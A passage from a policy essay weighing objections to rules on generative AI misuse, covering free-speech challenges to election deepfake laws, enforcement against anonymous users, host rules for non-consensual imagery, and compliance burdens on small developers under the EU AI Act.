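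The objection is stronger against rules on political fakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content, after a challenge by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. A US law against publishing weights might also be open to challenge, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though whether weights count as speech is unsettled. A narrow ban on sexual images of people who haven't consented is easier to defend, since it leaves almost all satire and political argument alone.

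Critics also complain that none of these rules can be enforced against an anonymous person with a downloaded model. That is largely correct for labelling, and the EU's labelling duty will work best on companies that meant to comply anyway.

The complaint is weaker for intimate imagery, because abusers depend on a fairly small number of suppliers and hosts. Civitai banned models of real people without any new law. Rules for hosts can make abuse less convenient even if they don't stop the most determined abusers.

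Small developers object that a university team of five cannot staff an ethics committee the way a company with hundreds of employees can. Crootof also warns that because a release cannot be undone, a strict precautionary rule would favour secrecy every time and could stifle useful research.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden, as the EU AI Act does by exempting research-only systems and capping a small firm's fine at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Funders could pay for shared reviewers, and Crootof suggests making research grants conditional on a proper risk assessment. Some precautions require few resources, such as releasing a speech model with a fixed set of voices, as Microsoft did with VibeVoice-Realtime.

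Exempting developers only because their models are small would be a mistake. The smaller version of the original VibeVoice can copy a stranger's voice, even though it is built on a language model no bigger than GPT-2.
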